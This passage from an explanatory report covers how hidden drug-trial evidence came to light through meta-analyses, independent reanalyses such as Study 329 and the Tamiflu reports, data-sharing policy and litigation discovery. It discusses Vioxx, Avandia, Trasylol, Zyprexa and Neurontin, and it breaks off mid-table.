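Merck's chief executive had told the Senate in November 2004 that the earlier trials combined showed no difference between Vioxx and placebo (Medical Xpress, 2009). His claim and the finding by Ross's team could both be true, because he was speaking of confirmed heart events, while the team counted every death and every relevant event that trial doctors had reported. Merck called the team's methods flawed, and all the team's members had consulted for plaintiffs. Repeatedly testing data as they accumulate also makes an early warning more likely to arise by chance, so the June 2001 result is weaker than it looks.

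### Avandia

GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) began selling the diabetes drug Avandia (rosiglitazone) in 1999. The FDA had approved it because it lowered blood sugar, a surrogate for the complications of diabetes, which include heart attacks. In May 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski published a meta-analysis in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that pooled the results of 42 trials. Much of their data came from a public register that GSK had set up to settle a lawsuit over paroxetine. Patients had 86 heart attacks on Avandia and 72 in the control groups. The odds of a heart attack were 43 per cent higher on Avandia (95 per cent confidence interval 3 to 98 per cent).

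Treating the 42 trials as one big trial would have hidden the difference. Of the roughly 15,600 patients who took Avandia, 0.55 per cent had a heart attack, compared with 0.59 per cent of the roughly 12,300 who did not. But many of the small, short trials had put far more patients on Avandia than on the control treatment. These patients had little time to have a heart attack, so including them lowered the combined Avandia rate. Nissen and Wolski avoided this distortion by comparing the groups within each trial before combining the results.

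GSK's own pooled analysis, which the company gave the FDA in 2006, found about 31 per cent more heart problems caused by poor blood flow. The FDA was still studying the analysis when the article came out.

Critics of the meta-analysis said that 158 heart attacks were too few to support its conclusion. Most of the trials had not been designed to measure heart attacks, Nissen and Wolski had no participant-level data, and their method left out trials in which nobody had a heart attack. Other standard methods gave smaller differences that were not statistically significant. GSK pointed to RECORD, its trial of 4,447 patients (unrelated to the rivaroxaban trial RECORD 4). The final results in 2009 showed 64 heart attacks on Avandia and 56 on other treatment, a hazard ratio of 1.14 with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.63. That interval is compatible with no harm and with more harm than Nissen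 and Wolski had estimated.

The FDA's advisers voted 20 to 3 in July 2007 that Avandia raised the risk of heart problems, and 22 to 1 to keep it on the market. In 2010 European regulators suspended it and the FDA restricted it to a small group of patients. GSK then had the Duke Clinical Research Institute review the outcomes of its RECORD trial. Duke's results were close to the original ones, and the FDA lifted most of its restrictions in 2013. In 2020 Joshua Wallach and colleagues analysed GSK's participant-level data from 33 trials. They found a clear increase in heart failure but could not tell whether the drug raised the risk of heart attacks (odds ratio 1.17, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.92 to 1.51).

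In 2012, GSK pleaded guilty to failing to give the FDA certain safety data on Avandia between 2001 and 2007, according to the US Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations*. The missing information included data from two studies that GSK had done because European regulators were worried about the drug's effects on the heart. The fine was $242.6 million. GSK paid another $657 million to settle civil claims that it had misled doctors about Avandia's safety, but those claims remain allegations. GSK's chief executive, Andrew Witty, said the conduct came from a different era at the company. The plea did not establish whether Avandia causes heart attacks, or whether the missing data would have led the FDA to act sooner.

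### Trasylol

Surgeons used Bayer's drug Trasylol (aprotinin) to reduce bleeding in heart operations. In January 2006 two published studies linked it to kidney damage, and one also linked it to heart attacks and strokes. The FDA began a review and scheduled a meeting of its advisers for 21 September. Bayer had meanwhile hired a contractor, i3 Drug Safety, to examine the hospital records of 67,000 bypass patients, 30,000 of whom had received Trasylol. The preliminary results suggested that patients given Trasylol were more likely to die or to have kidney failure, heart failure or a stroke.

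Bayer had those results before the meeting but did not mention them. The advisers endorsed the drug's safety and effectiveness 18 to 0, with one abstention, according to Bayer's *FDA Advisory Committee Strongly Endorses Use of Trasylol® in CABG Surgery Patients* (2006). The FDA says Bayer told it about the study on 27 September, and the agency warned the public two days later. MM&M's *Bayer suspends two in drug safety investigation* reports that the agency learned of the study from Alexander Walker, a Harvard professor who had worked on it. Both accounts could be true if Walker told the agency before Bayer did.

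Bayer hired an outside lawyer, William Taylor, who found that only two employees, both in the drug safety office in Germany, had known about the results. They doubted the study's methods, sent the contractor questions on 18 September and thought it premature to disclose anything before they had answers. Bayer called this a serious error of judgement. It also said that its managers had intended to tell the FDA about the study before the meeting, but that nobody told the US department responsible. Taylor attributed this to human error and found no intent to conceal the study. Because he was working for Bayer, his report is less independent than a court's findings would be.

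The two employees had a reasonable scientific point. Doctors had chosen who received Trasylol, and they may have given it to the sickest patients, who were more likely to die anyway. The FDA said the same in its warning. But the advisers had met to weigh two published studies with the same weakness, so they could have weighed a third. The advisers also lacked full access to the data behind one of the published studies. Pallarito's *Dispute highlights pitfalls in drug review process* gives both sides' accounts of why. The FDA said that the study's lead researcher, Dennis Mangano, had set conditions that prevented an independent check, while Mangano said that he had dropped them and the agency then declined his offer.

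Bayer suspended worldwide sales of Trasylol (aprotinin) in November 2007. A randomised trial called BART then found that deaths were about 50 per cent more common on Trasylol than on two older drugs (relative risk 1.53, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.06 to 2.22), according to *The aprotinin saga and the risks of conducting meta-analyses*. Earlier pooled analyses of randomised trials had found no increase in deaths. Canada lifted its suspension in 2011 and European regulators followed in 2012, according to *Aprotinin in high-risk isolated coronary artery bypass graft patients*. BART's researchers objected that safer drugs were available.

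### The powers Congress added in 2007

Before 2007 the FDA could ask a company to study a possible harm after an ordinary approval, but it usually could not require the study, and it had to negotiate label changes. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of September 2007 gave the agency stronger powers over such studies and over labels, and it expanded trial registration.

The FDA can now require a study or trial when it sees a sign of serious risk or has reason to look for one. It must first decide that adverse event reports and its own monitoring would not be enough, and it can demand a new trial only if a less burdensome study would not be enough either. It can also order label changes. Once it notifies a company of new safety information, the company has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why none is needed. If the company and the FDA can't agree, the FDA can impose the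 change. A company that disobeys risks fines of up to $250,000 per violation, rising to $10 million if it persists.

Congress also told the FDA to search for harms itself instead of waiting for reports, and set a target of covering 100 million patients by July 2012. The resulting system, Sentinel, lets the agency query insurance claims and health records held by outside organisations. In 2012 the FDA used an early version to check reports of bleeding in patients taking the new blood thinner dabigatran. It found that dabigatran patients did not seem to bleed more often than patients starting warfarin, an older drug. Sentinel can quickly count harms in very large groups, but its records have the same weakness as the Trasylol study, because doctors chose who got which drug.

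Companies often finish required studies late. Steven Woloshin and colleagues followed 614 studies that the FDA had required or companies had promised for drugs approved in 2009 and 2010. Five to six years later, companies had completed 54 per cent and had not started 20 per cent. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found that, of 104 accelerated-approval applications with unfinished confirmatory trials, 35 had at least one such trial past its original completion date.

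Official figures can make the progress of studies look better than it is, because the FDA counts a study that has not begun as on schedule if its planned start date has not arrived. Some studies are also hard to carry out once doctors suspect that a drug is harmful. The FDA required GSK to compare Avandia with a rival diabetes drug, but some of the agency's staff thought it unethical to give patients Avandia, which looked more dangerous. The FDA halted the trial in 2010, before researchers could determine whether Avandia was more dangerous than its rival.

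## Reanalysis by independent researchers

University researchers produced some of the most damaging analyses of Vioxx and Avandia, largely because lawsuits had pushed the companies to release results. For other drugs, outside researchers often have only the journal article. With fuller records, they can do much of what FDA reviewers do and publish the details.

### What outsiders can obtain

| Record | What it adds | Who can usually get it |
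|---|---|---|
| Journal article | The totals and averages that the authors chose to present | Anyone, sometimes for a fee |
| Clinical study report | The protocol, its amendments, all planned outcomes and long tables of adverse events | Anyone, for some drugs sold in Europe or Canada; otherwise only with the company's help |
| Participant-level data | Each patient's scores and harms, so that outsiders can rerun the analysis with other assumptions | Researchers whose proposal the company or a review panel accepts |
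| Case report forms | What the trial doctor recorded, before the sponsor coded it | Almost nobody |

For the invented painkiller, the article might report only that 50 patients improved on the drug and 35 on placebo. The clinical study report would add that eight of the 50 had quit the trial early. With participant-level data, a researcher could count those eight as failures and find that the drug no longer passed. A case report form might show that one of the eight quit after becoming suicidal, which the sponsor had coded as a change of mood.

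Germany's institute for assessing treatments, IQWiG, compared the documents available for 268 studies. The clinical study reports gave complete information on 90 per cent of the items it needed, such as how patients were randomised and what harms they suffered, according to *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency*. Registry reports did so for 51 per cent and journal articles for 46 per cent. When IQWiG assessed the antidepressant reboxetine, the maker handed over the relevant reports only after an intense public debate. About three-quarters of the patient data had never been published. When those data were included, reboxetine worked no better than placebo.

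### Study 329 as planned and as published

In 1994 SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, began testing its antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in teenagers with major depression. Twelve psychiatric centres in the United States and Canada randomly assigned 275 patients aged 12 to 18 to eight weeks of paroxetine, imipramine (an older antidepressant) or a placebo. Patients and doctors were not supposed to know which treatment each patient was taking.

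The protocol named two primary outcomes. One was the average fall in patients' scores on the Hamilton depression scale, which here ran from 0 to 52. The other was the share of patients who responded, meaning their score fell by at least half or ended at 8 or below. The six secondary outcomes included the doctor's overall impression and measures of how patients coped with daily life. The company considered a four-point advantage over placebo on the Hamilton scale large enough to matter to patients.

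Neither paroxetine nor imipramine did significantly better than placebo on any of the eight outcomes specified in the protocol. The 2001 article in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry* nevertheless called paroxetine "generally well tolerated and effective", based on four measures that were not in the protocol. Under the protocol, patients counted as responders if their score on the Hamilton depression scale fell to 8 or below, or fell by at least half. One of the new measures counted only patients who finished at 8 or below. Paroxetine did significantly better than placebo on this narrower measure but not on the planned one.

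According to the company's study report, the four measures came from an analysis plan that staff developed about two months before the unblinding. If so, nobody chose them because of the results. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) write in *Restoring Study 329* that they repeatedly asked GSK for evidence of this plan and received none. The study report compared the groups on 28 measures. If those measures were unrelated, a useless drug would have about an even chance of significantly beating placebo on at least one. Depression measures overlap a good deal, so the true chance was lower, but a false positive on one measure would also make false positives on others more likely.

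### The 2015 reanalysis

Le Noury's team worked under the Restoring Invisible and Abandoned Trials (RIAT) initiative. Its founders had announced in 2013 that outsiders should publish or correct misreported trials if companies did not. GSK did not offer to correct Study 329, but it gave the team participant-level data and, in December 2013, approved their analysis plan, which followed the original protocol.

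| | Paroxetine | Imipramine | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients randomised | 93 | 95 | 87 |
| Average fall in Hamilton score | 10.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Patients who responded | 66.7% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour: 2001 article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| The same: company's study report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| The same: 2015 reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

Paroxetine's advantage over placebo was 1.6 points, well short of four points. The p-values for differences among the three groups were 0.20 for the Hamilton score and 0.27 for response. The protocol allowed a comparison of one drug with placebo only if the three-group test was significant, a rule that some statisticians consider too strict. Dropping the rule would not make the results significant, because a simple test of paroxetine against placebo gives p-values of about 0.17 and 0.12.

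These efficacy figures matched those in the company's own study report, so anyone with that report could have seen that the trial had failed on its planned outcomes. An FDA reviewer concluded in 2002 that it "should be considered as a failed trial" (quoted in Doshi 2015, *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment*). American doctors wrote more than two million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents that year, according to the New York attorney general's office.

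The suicidal events are harder to count. The company had coded most of them as "emotional lability", and the reanalysis also included the weeks in which patients tapered off their drug. Le Noury and colleagues concede that other researchers might classify three of the cases differently. They ran no significance tests on harms because they knew of no valid way to interpret such tests. With that caveat, an exact test comparing paroxetine with placebo gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.2 for the original article's counts and 0.02 for the reanalysis's.

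A later analysis covered the 119 patients who stayed in the trial for another six months. Over the whole trial, 15 patients on paroxetine, 9 on imipramine and 5 on placebo had suicide-related events (Therapeutics Initiative, *Study 329*, 2016). The eight-week comparison is more reliable because far fewer patients remained in the later phase, and those who stay in a trial may differ from those who leave.

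### Harms that never left the forms

To reassess the harms, Le Noury and colleagues wanted the original case report forms. GSK let them see about 77,000 pages, but only through a remote desktop that showed one page at a time and did not allow printing. Checking a third of the forms took about a thousand hours. The team chose the 85 patients who had withdrawn and eight others known to have become suicidal, and compared their forms with the adverse events listed in the company's study report.

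| | Paroxetine | Imipramine | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients whose forms the team checked | 31 | 40 | 22 |
| Adverse events on the forms | 159 | 257 | 77 |
| Adverse events in the company's listings | 136 | 240 | 67 |
| Missing from the listings | 23 | 17 | 10 |

The listings omitted about the same share of events on paroxetine (14 per cent) as on placebo (13 per cent), which looks more like careless copying than a plan to protect the drug. But 12 of the 23 missing paroxetine events were psychiatric, the kind of harm that mattered most. The team had picked patients who did badly, so the omission rate may not apply to other patients. The forms they checked were also missing at least 1,000 pages.

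The way the 2001 article grouped adverse events hid more harm than copying errors did. It put psychiatric harms under "nervous system" along with headaches and dizziness, which were common in every group. It listed 115 nervous system events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo, a ratio of 1.8. Without the headaches and dizziness, the counts are 61 and 15, a ratio of about four. Readers could have done this subtraction from the published article, but only if they suspected that the category mixed minor complaints with serious ones.

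### The original authors' reply

Nine of the 22 original authors expressed "strong disagreement" with the reanalysis in a statement to Retraction Watch, a website that tracks problems in published research. They denied that their article was ghostwritten, saying that academic investigators were its main writers and the company had helped. In a letter quoted in the Psychiatric News article *Will Paroxetine Controversy Change Clinical Practice?*, they added that anyone could do better with 15 years of improved methods for analysing adverse events, and that calling the trial misreported was "pejorative and wrong".

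The trial's original investigators have a point about the coding of harms, since the protocol did not specify a coding dictionary and the one used in the reanalysis became standard only later. Their defence on efficacy is much weaker, because the reanalysis used the company's own 1994 protocol and the FDA's reviewer had already reached the same conclusion in 2002.

Le Noury's team had its own conflicts of interest. David Healy had been an expert witness for people suing GSK over paroxetine, and a law firm had paid Jon Jureidini to analyse documents on Study 329. The team admitted that any group like theirs might be biased, because some members had come together over doubts about the original article. They posted their data and programming code so that others could check their work.

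The reanalysis probably had little effect on prescribing. In 2004, after pooling many trials, the FDA had added a boxed warning to antidepressants about suicidal behaviour in young people, and by 2015 few doctors were still giving paroxetine to children. Mark Olfson, a Columbia psychiatrist who worked on neither study, told Psychiatric News that the wider evidence still supported drugs of this type for depressed adolescents. One failed trial of paroxetine can't show that other drugs of this type, such as fluoxetine, don't work.

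### The journal's review

The journal attached no notice to the article for 24 years. Its editor looked into the complaints and decided in 2010 to take no action, but never published his findings. On 30 September 2025 the journal attached an expression of concern, which warns readers while an inquiry continues. Doshi complained that the notice did not describe the concerns, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025).

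Three weeks earlier, the lawyer George Murgatroyd had sued the journal's owner and its publisher, Elsevier, to force a retraction. He and Jureidini think the lawsuit prompted the notice. It may have affected the timing, but the review seems to have started before the suit was filed. MISSD's *Medical Journal May Retract Article That Made False Safety Claims about Paxil* (2025), a post by an advocacy group, relayed a news report in August that the journal was considering retraction. Murgatroyd himself wrote in March 2026 that the investigation was entering its ninth month (*Formal Request for MEDLINE/PubMed Reevaluation* (2026)).

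A judge dismissed Murgatroyd's case on 24 March 2026. Murgatroyd had sued under a consumer protection law, and the judge held that he had not plausibly shown that a journal article is a consumer good or service. He can file again with a different argument. The journal's review was still open in April, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026).

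### The Tamiflu reports

Governments spent billions of dollars stockpiling the influenza drug Tamiflu (oseltamivir), partly because they believed it would keep people out of hospital. Most of the evidence for this came from a 2003 article that pooled ten trials by the manufacturer, Roche. Only two of the ten had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*.

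In 2009 a Cochrane team updating its review of influenza drugs asked Roche for the data behind the article. Roche refused in October because another group was already doing a similar analysis. It then offered the data under an agreement that would have kept both the data and the agreement secret, and the team declined to sign. In December Roche publicly promised "full study reports" within days. The team received about 3,200 pages, which were only parts of the ten reports.

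*The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) describes the next year and a half of correspondence. Roche said that the team had all the detail it needed, that some of its members lacked independence, and that assessing detailed data was a job for regulators. Yet the European Medicines Agency did not have the full reports for at least 15 Tamiflu trials either, apparently because it had not asked for them. The agency did give the Cochrane team tens of thousands of pages in 2011.

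Roche agreed to release its Tamiflu reports in 2013. For *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014) obtained 107 clinical study reports on Tamiflu and a similar drug, zanamivir, from the two manufacturers and the European agency. The review appeared in April 2014, about four and a half years after the first refusal.

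The reanalysis found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by 16.8 hours, from 7 days to 6.3, and had no significant effect on hospital admissions. Fewer patients on the drug reported pneumonia, but the difference was not significant in the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form. The drug caused nausea in about one extra patient in 28 and vomiting in about one in 22. The study reports also included serious adverse events from trials whose published articles had mentioned none, and showed that the placebo did not look identical to the drug in 11 trials. Taken preventively, Tamiflu reduced symptomatic influenza by about 3 cases per 100 people.

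Other officials and doctors learned from the reanalysis much of what the FDA had known since 1999. When the FDA approved Tamiflu that year, it concluded that the trials had not shown that the drug reduced complications, and it required the label to say so. The US Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, still told the public that the drug would reduce hospital admissions and save lives. In 2017 the World Health Organization moved Tamiflu to a lower tier of its list of essential medicines.

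### Who disagreed about Tamiflu

The main dispute is about which patients to count. The Cochrane team analysed all randomised patients, including those who turned out not to have influenza. A rival analysis, funded by Roche, looked separately at patients with laboratory-confirmed influenza. In that group, 0.6 per cent of those on Tamiflu went into hospital, compared with 1.7 per cent on placebo. Hurt and Kelly (2016), in *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, find such secondary results less convincing than the effect on symptoms, on which the two analyses largely agree.

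Counting only infected patients excludes people with colds, which an influenza drug should not be expected to cure, but it may bias the comparison between Tamiflu and placebo. Patients on Tamiflu were less likely than those on placebo to show a large rise in antibodies, which is one of the ways doctors confirm an infection. If the drug affects who counts as infected, the two infected groups are no longer comparable. Outsiders can examine this problem only with the detailed reports. In 2023 another team pooled 15 trials in infected outpatients and again found no clear reduction in hospital admissions.

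Hurt and Kelly also distinguish mild from severe influenza. The placebo-controlled trials mostly enrolled people well enough to stay at home. In an analysis of 78 observational studies, again funded by Roche, adults who started Tamiflu within 48 hours during the 2009 pandemic had half the odds of dying that untreated adults had. Doctors chose whom to treat, so these studies may overstate the benefit, but Hurt and Kelly consider them good enough to justify stockpiles for severely ill patients. The Cochrane review doesn't rule out a benefit for these patients, because it included no trials of them.

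### How often reanalysis changes the conclusion

In 2014, Shanil Ebrahim and colleagues searched for published reanalyses of trials and found only 37. Five were by teams with no member from the original study. Thirteen of the 37 (35 per cent) reached a different conclusion about which patients doctors should treat. Most of these favoured treating more patients, unlike the reanalysis of Study 329.

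Researchers may publish a reanalysis mainly when it changes the findings, so the share of all trials whose conclusions would change is probably below a third. Florian Naudet and colleagues avoided this problem in 2018 by requesting data for all 37 eligible trials in two journals that require data sharing. They received data for 17 trials and fully reproduced the main results of 14. The conclusions also held in the others they could check.

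*Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* later applied the same approach to a random sample of 62 trials used for European approvals. The researchers received data for ten, typically after more than eight months, and reproduced the conclusions of all ten. This is reassuring about the trials that companies share, but it doesn't show whether the conclusions of the other 52 could be reproduced. The researchers also tested only the reported analyses and didn't check the data against the case report forms, where the missing harms in Study 329 were found.

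### Objections to sharing data

In *Open Clinical Trial Data for All?* (2012), Eichler, Abadie and colleagues, who worked at European drug regulators, warned that independent researchers have motives too. Reporting a surprising danger makes a more interesting article than confirming the original results, and someone who tests enough possible harms will probably find an apparent one by chance. A false alarm could lead patients to stop taking a drug they need or to refuse a vaccine.

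Independent researchers have raised false alarms, though not because of open data. The regulators cite reports linking the lung drug tiotropium to heart problems and a group of blood pressure drugs to cancer. Those reports were based on summary results, and fuller data later helped dispel the alarms. The regulators' remedy is to require an analysis plan before releasing data, as GSK did for Study 329, and to examine independent work as closely as a company's. A hostile researcher could still choose a misleading question, but the plan would make that choice visible.

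Privacy is a more serious concern for participant-level data. Removing names may not protect someone with a very rare disease, because age, country and date of diagnosis might be enough to identify them. Researchers can work inside a secure system and sign a contract not to identify anyone, but this makes access slow, as it was for Le Noury's team. Protocols and analysis plans contain no patient records, so privacy is no reason to withhold them.

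Companies also argue that rivals could exploit their data, for example by copying a successful trial design or using the reports to seek approval in a country with weak protection for test data. Manufacturing methods can be trade secrets, but data on a drug's harms, such as heart attacks, are a different kind of information. Eichler and colleagues agreed that trial data should not count as commercially confidential, partly because patients volunteer to add to medical knowledge.

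### What companies and regulators release today

In 2014 the European Medicines Agency adopted a policy of publishing the clinical study reports behind its decisions, with personal details and some commercial information removed. The first reports appeared in October 2016. The agency suspended most publication in 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, and resumed in September 2023, starting with drugs that contain new active substances. In 2020 the EU's highest court rejected companies' claims that such reports are presumed confidential. A separate EU law requires companies to post reports of newer trials once a drug is authorised. Neither the agency's policy nor this law makes participant-level data public.

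Researchers mostly depend on voluntary platforms for those data. GSK opened one in 2013 that other companies later joined, and Yale's YODA Project and the non-profit Vivli offer similar services. A researcher submits a proposal and an analysis plan, a panel reviews them, and successful applicants usually work on the data in a secure online system. Each company decides which trials to include. Journals could do more to make authors share data. Naudet and colleagues argue in *Medical journal requirements for clinical trial data sharing* that editors ask authors for a data-sharing plan without making sure that anyone shares the data. According to *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data*, many available datasets go unused, partly because universities reward new publications more than checking old ones.

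The FDA has more trial data than any other body but releases very little. It publishes its reviews of approved drugs and normally keeps clinical study reports and participant-level data confidential. In *The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted*, Morten and Kapczynski (2021) argue that federal law does not require this secrecy, contrary to the FDA's usual view. They want the agency to publish safety and efficacy data when it approves a drug and to release the most sensitive data under contracts that protect patients and favour health researchers over rival companies. They say Freedom of Information Act requests are too slow and don't allow such conditions.

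Morten and Kapczynski give examples suggesting that outside researchers can help the FDA as well as embarrass it. In 2005 independent researchers spotted a heart risk in the diabetes drug muraglitazar that the FDA and its advisers had missed, and the drug never reached the market. Another group obtained internal FDA data showing that doctors were prescribing fast-acting fentanyl to patients for whom it was too dangerous, and the agency then tightened its rules. Morten and Kapczynski accept that data achieve little unless someone pays skilled people to analyse them.

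The FDA has become more open about its refusals. In July 2025 it published more than 200 complete response letters, all for products that it had later approved. In September it added 89 letters on other applications and promised to release new ones soon after sending them. Previously the public often had to rely on the company's version. When FDA researchers compared 61 letters with company announcements in 2015, they found that 11 companies had announced nothing and another 13 had mentioned none of the agency's reasons. Seven of the letters reported more deaths among treated patients, and only one company disclosed this.

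The FDA made the change without a new law, which supports the argument that some of its secrecy was a choice. But a letter contains only the agency's reasons, not the trial data, so nobody can use it to rerun a trial's analysis. Drugs approved the first time, including Vioxx and Tavneos, have no such letter.

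## What lawsuits reveal that regulators did not see

A clinical study report doesn't include the emails in which a company's staff discuss a drug's dangers or decide what to tell doctors. People who sue the company can demand those emails through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents. Discovery exposed the first Tavneos analysis and much of what the public knows about Vioxx.

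### How discovery works

Suppose a woman has a heart attack after taking the invented painkiller and sues its maker. Unless the judge dismisses her complaint at the outset, her lawyers can demand any company documents relevant to it, such as safety reports, instructions to sales staff and drafts of the statistical analysis plan. The company can demand her medical records. It may withhold confidential exchanges with its lawyers, and the judge settles disputes about what is relevant. Either side can also subpoena outsiders, such as the contract research organisation that ran the trial. Journalists, other patients and the FDA can't use her lawsuit to demand anything, because they are not parties to it.

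Her lawyers can also take depositions, questioning witnesses under oath before the trial while a court reporter records every answer. If the company's head of drug safety once wrote in an email that the heart attacks worried him, a lawyer can show it to him and ask whom he told. An FDA reviewer, by contrast, usually sends written questions to the company, which decides who answers them.

Few patients could pay for this alone. Their lawyers usually cover the costs in return for a share of any award, and spread those costs over many clients. When people file similar suits in federal courts around the country, a panel of judges can send all the suits to one judge for the stages before trial, an arrangement called multidistrict litigation. The litigation over the antipsychotic Zyprexa involved some 30,000 suits, according to Judge Jack Weinstein in *Zyprexa Litigation* (2007). Committees of patients'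 lawyers obtained millions of documents and shared them with the lawyers in every pending case.

A company can hand documents to its opponent in a lawsuit without making them public. Lawyers once had to file discovery material with the court, where anyone could read it, but rule changes in the 1980s and 1990s let them exchange it privately (Reuters, *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids*, 2019). The judge almost always adds a protective order, which forbids the lawyers and their experts from sharing confidential material. In large cases, the company itself marks documents as confidential and has to justify the marking only if someone challenges it.

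Sealing applies to documents a lawyer has filed with the court, for example to support an argument that the case should go to trial. The law presumes that these filings are public. In most courts, a judge who seals them must weigh the public interest and explain the decision.

The public can read a document if a lawyer files it publicly or shows it to a jury. Some settlements also require a company to publish its files, and occasionally somebody leaks them. The University of California, San Francisco keeps many of these papers in a free online archive. The archive began with tobacco companies' files and later added papers from a whistleblower's suit over the epilepsy drug Neurontin. Since 2021 the university has also run a collection of opioid companies' documents with Johns Hopkins University.

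### Who sues, and over what

| Type of suit | Who sues | What they accuse the company of | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product liability | Injured patients | Selling a harmful drug or failing to warn of its risks | Zyprexa |
| Shareholder | Investors | Misleading them about the business | Tavneos |
| State | A state's attorney general | Breaking state law, for instance by deceiving doctors | OxyContin |
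| Whistleblower | An insider, on the government's behalf, for up to 30 per cent of the money recovered | Causing the government to pay for drugs it should not have paid for | Neurontin |

A patient who sues has to prove that the drug caused her illness, which can be very hard with something as common as a heart attack, but an investor doesn't have to prove that anyone fell ill. A whistleblower knows something about the company's conduct before discovery begins, and often has documents to support it.

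Some groups sue the regulator instead. In 2001 the FDA refused to approve the painkiller Bextra for acute pain, and it kept the data from the acute pain trials secret at the manufacturer's request. Public Citizen sued and obtained most of the safety information. According to the group, an FDA medical officer had found an excess of serious adverse events, including deaths. The drug left the market about a year later.

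### Lawyers as safety researchers

In *The Role of Litigation in Defining Drug Risks* (2007), Kesselheim and Avorn described lawyers and their clients as "drug safety researchers of last resort". Lawyers have a motive to search, because they get paid if they find something damaging that the company did not disclose. A court can force the company to hand over its files, whereas the FDA has no general power to subpoena them. A large group of plaintiffs can also pay people to read millions of pages, which a review team can't get through in its ten-month deadline. Kesselheim and Avorn add that the threat of damages may lead companies to disclose a risk in the first place.

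A study of eight drugs included the cholesterol drug Baycol, which its maker, Bayer, withdrew after doctors linked it to 31 deaths. Lawsuits revealed that by 1999 Bayer had received reports suggesting that Baycol carried ten times the risk of severe muscle breakdown seen with similar drugs, and that it had not processed all of these reports. A company official wrote about bad news that "if we don't have it, we can't give it to them", meaning the FDA. A regulator that relies on a company's safety reports can't easily discover reports the company hasn't processed.

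Lawsuits have also exposed the FDA's own delays. Documents from litigation over the stomach drug Propulsid showed that the agency had negotiated with the manufacturer for five years about adding known heart risks to the label.

These examples show that lawsuits can uncover important evidence, but not how often they do. Kesselheim and Avorn chose drugs that had already attracted lawsuits, and they acknowledge that new trial data and doctors' experience also contributed to the changes that followed. Lawyers also read selectively, since they are paid to find what helps their clients.

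### The Zyprexa documents

Eli Lilly's Zyprexa treats schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. Within a few years of its approval in 1996, researchers had linked it to weight gain and diabetes. Several patients sued in early 2003, saying Lilly had not warned them properly, and by September the FDA had required a more prominent diabetes warning. In June 2005 Lilly announced it would pay $690 million to settle more than 8,000 claims. The agreement kept the discovery documents secret, including data on how often patients gained weight or developed diabetes.

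In December 2006 the reporter Alex Berenson described some of the documents in the *New York Times*. They indicated that Lilly had long played down research linking Zyprexa to weight gain and high blood sugar. Lilly had told its sales staff, "Don't introduce the issue!!!" Another of his articles reported that Lilly had promoted the drug for an unapproved use. The FDA already knew about the link with diabetes, so the main news was what the company had known and what it had told its sales staff to do.

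Berenson got the documents with the help of David Egilman, a doctor whom the patients' lawyers had hired as an expert. Egilman had agreed in writing to obey the protective order, but the order covered the possibility that another court might subpoena the documents. Berenson gave him the name of James Gottstein, a lawyer in Alaska, who joined an unrelated case there and subpoenaed the files from Egilman. Weinstein found that the two men had deliberately kept Lilly from learning about the final subpoena in time to object. Gottstein then sent copies to Berenson and more than a dozen others, including congressional staff and mental health activists, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Wiki Web site no longer enjoined Eli Lilly case*.

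In February 2007 Weinstein called the three men conspirators. He issued an injunction against Egilman, Gottstein and the recipients who had not returned their copies, but he did not restrict newspapers or websites, or stop anyone from discussing the contents. A lawyer for the *Times* said the ruling greatly exaggerated Berenson's role. The New York Times (2007) reported that Lilly called the documents "cherry-picked". That caution is reasonable because Lilly's opponents had selected the papers, although Lilly could have released others to provide the missing context.

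The judge also objected that none of the three had taken the lawful route of asking the court to unseal the documents. Anyone could do this, even someone outside the case, and Lilly would then have had to justify keeping them secret. FindLaw's *A New York Times Reporter's First Amendment Civil Disobedience Claim* calls Berenson's failure to try this a crucial mistake. But the request might well have failed, because Weinstein read a sample of the leaked papers and concluded they were mainly trade secrets and commercial information that deserved protection. He unsealed many Zyprexa documents only in September 2008, in a related case brought by insurers and others who had paid for the drug.

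Egilman paid Lilly $100,000 in 2007 to end the dispute. In January 2009 Lilly pleaded guilty to illegally marketing Zyprexa and agreed to pay $1.4 billion. In *The Federal Judiciary in the 21st Century*, Levine and Girion (2019) told Congress about both payments as an example of the risks people take to get around court secrecy.

### Neurontin's planned and published outcomes

The Neurontin documents are better evidence that lawsuits can reveal what regulators miss, because researchers could compare the company's plans with what it published. The FDA approved Neurontin (gabapentin) for epilepsy and later for nerve pain after shingles. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other, "off-label" uses, but companies generally may not promote those uses. In 1996 David Franklin, a former employee of the manufacturer Parke-Davis, filed a whistleblower suit accusing it of promoting Neurontin off-label.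 Pfizer, which had since acquired the business, paid $430 million in criminal fines and civil penalties in 2004, according to The Pharma Letter's *Pfizer disputes NEJM findings of skewing data on Neurontin*.

Consumers and health insurers also sued to recover what they had spent on the drug. Discovery in their case produced protocols and internal reports for company trials in migraine, bipolar disorder and two kinds of pain. In a 2009 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Swaroop Vedula and colleagues compared these documents with the published articles on the trials. They had documents for 20 trials, 12 of which had been published. In eight of the 12 articles, the primary outcomes differed from those in the protocol.

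| Primary outcomes in the 12 published trials | Number |
|---|---|
| Planned in the protocols | 21 |
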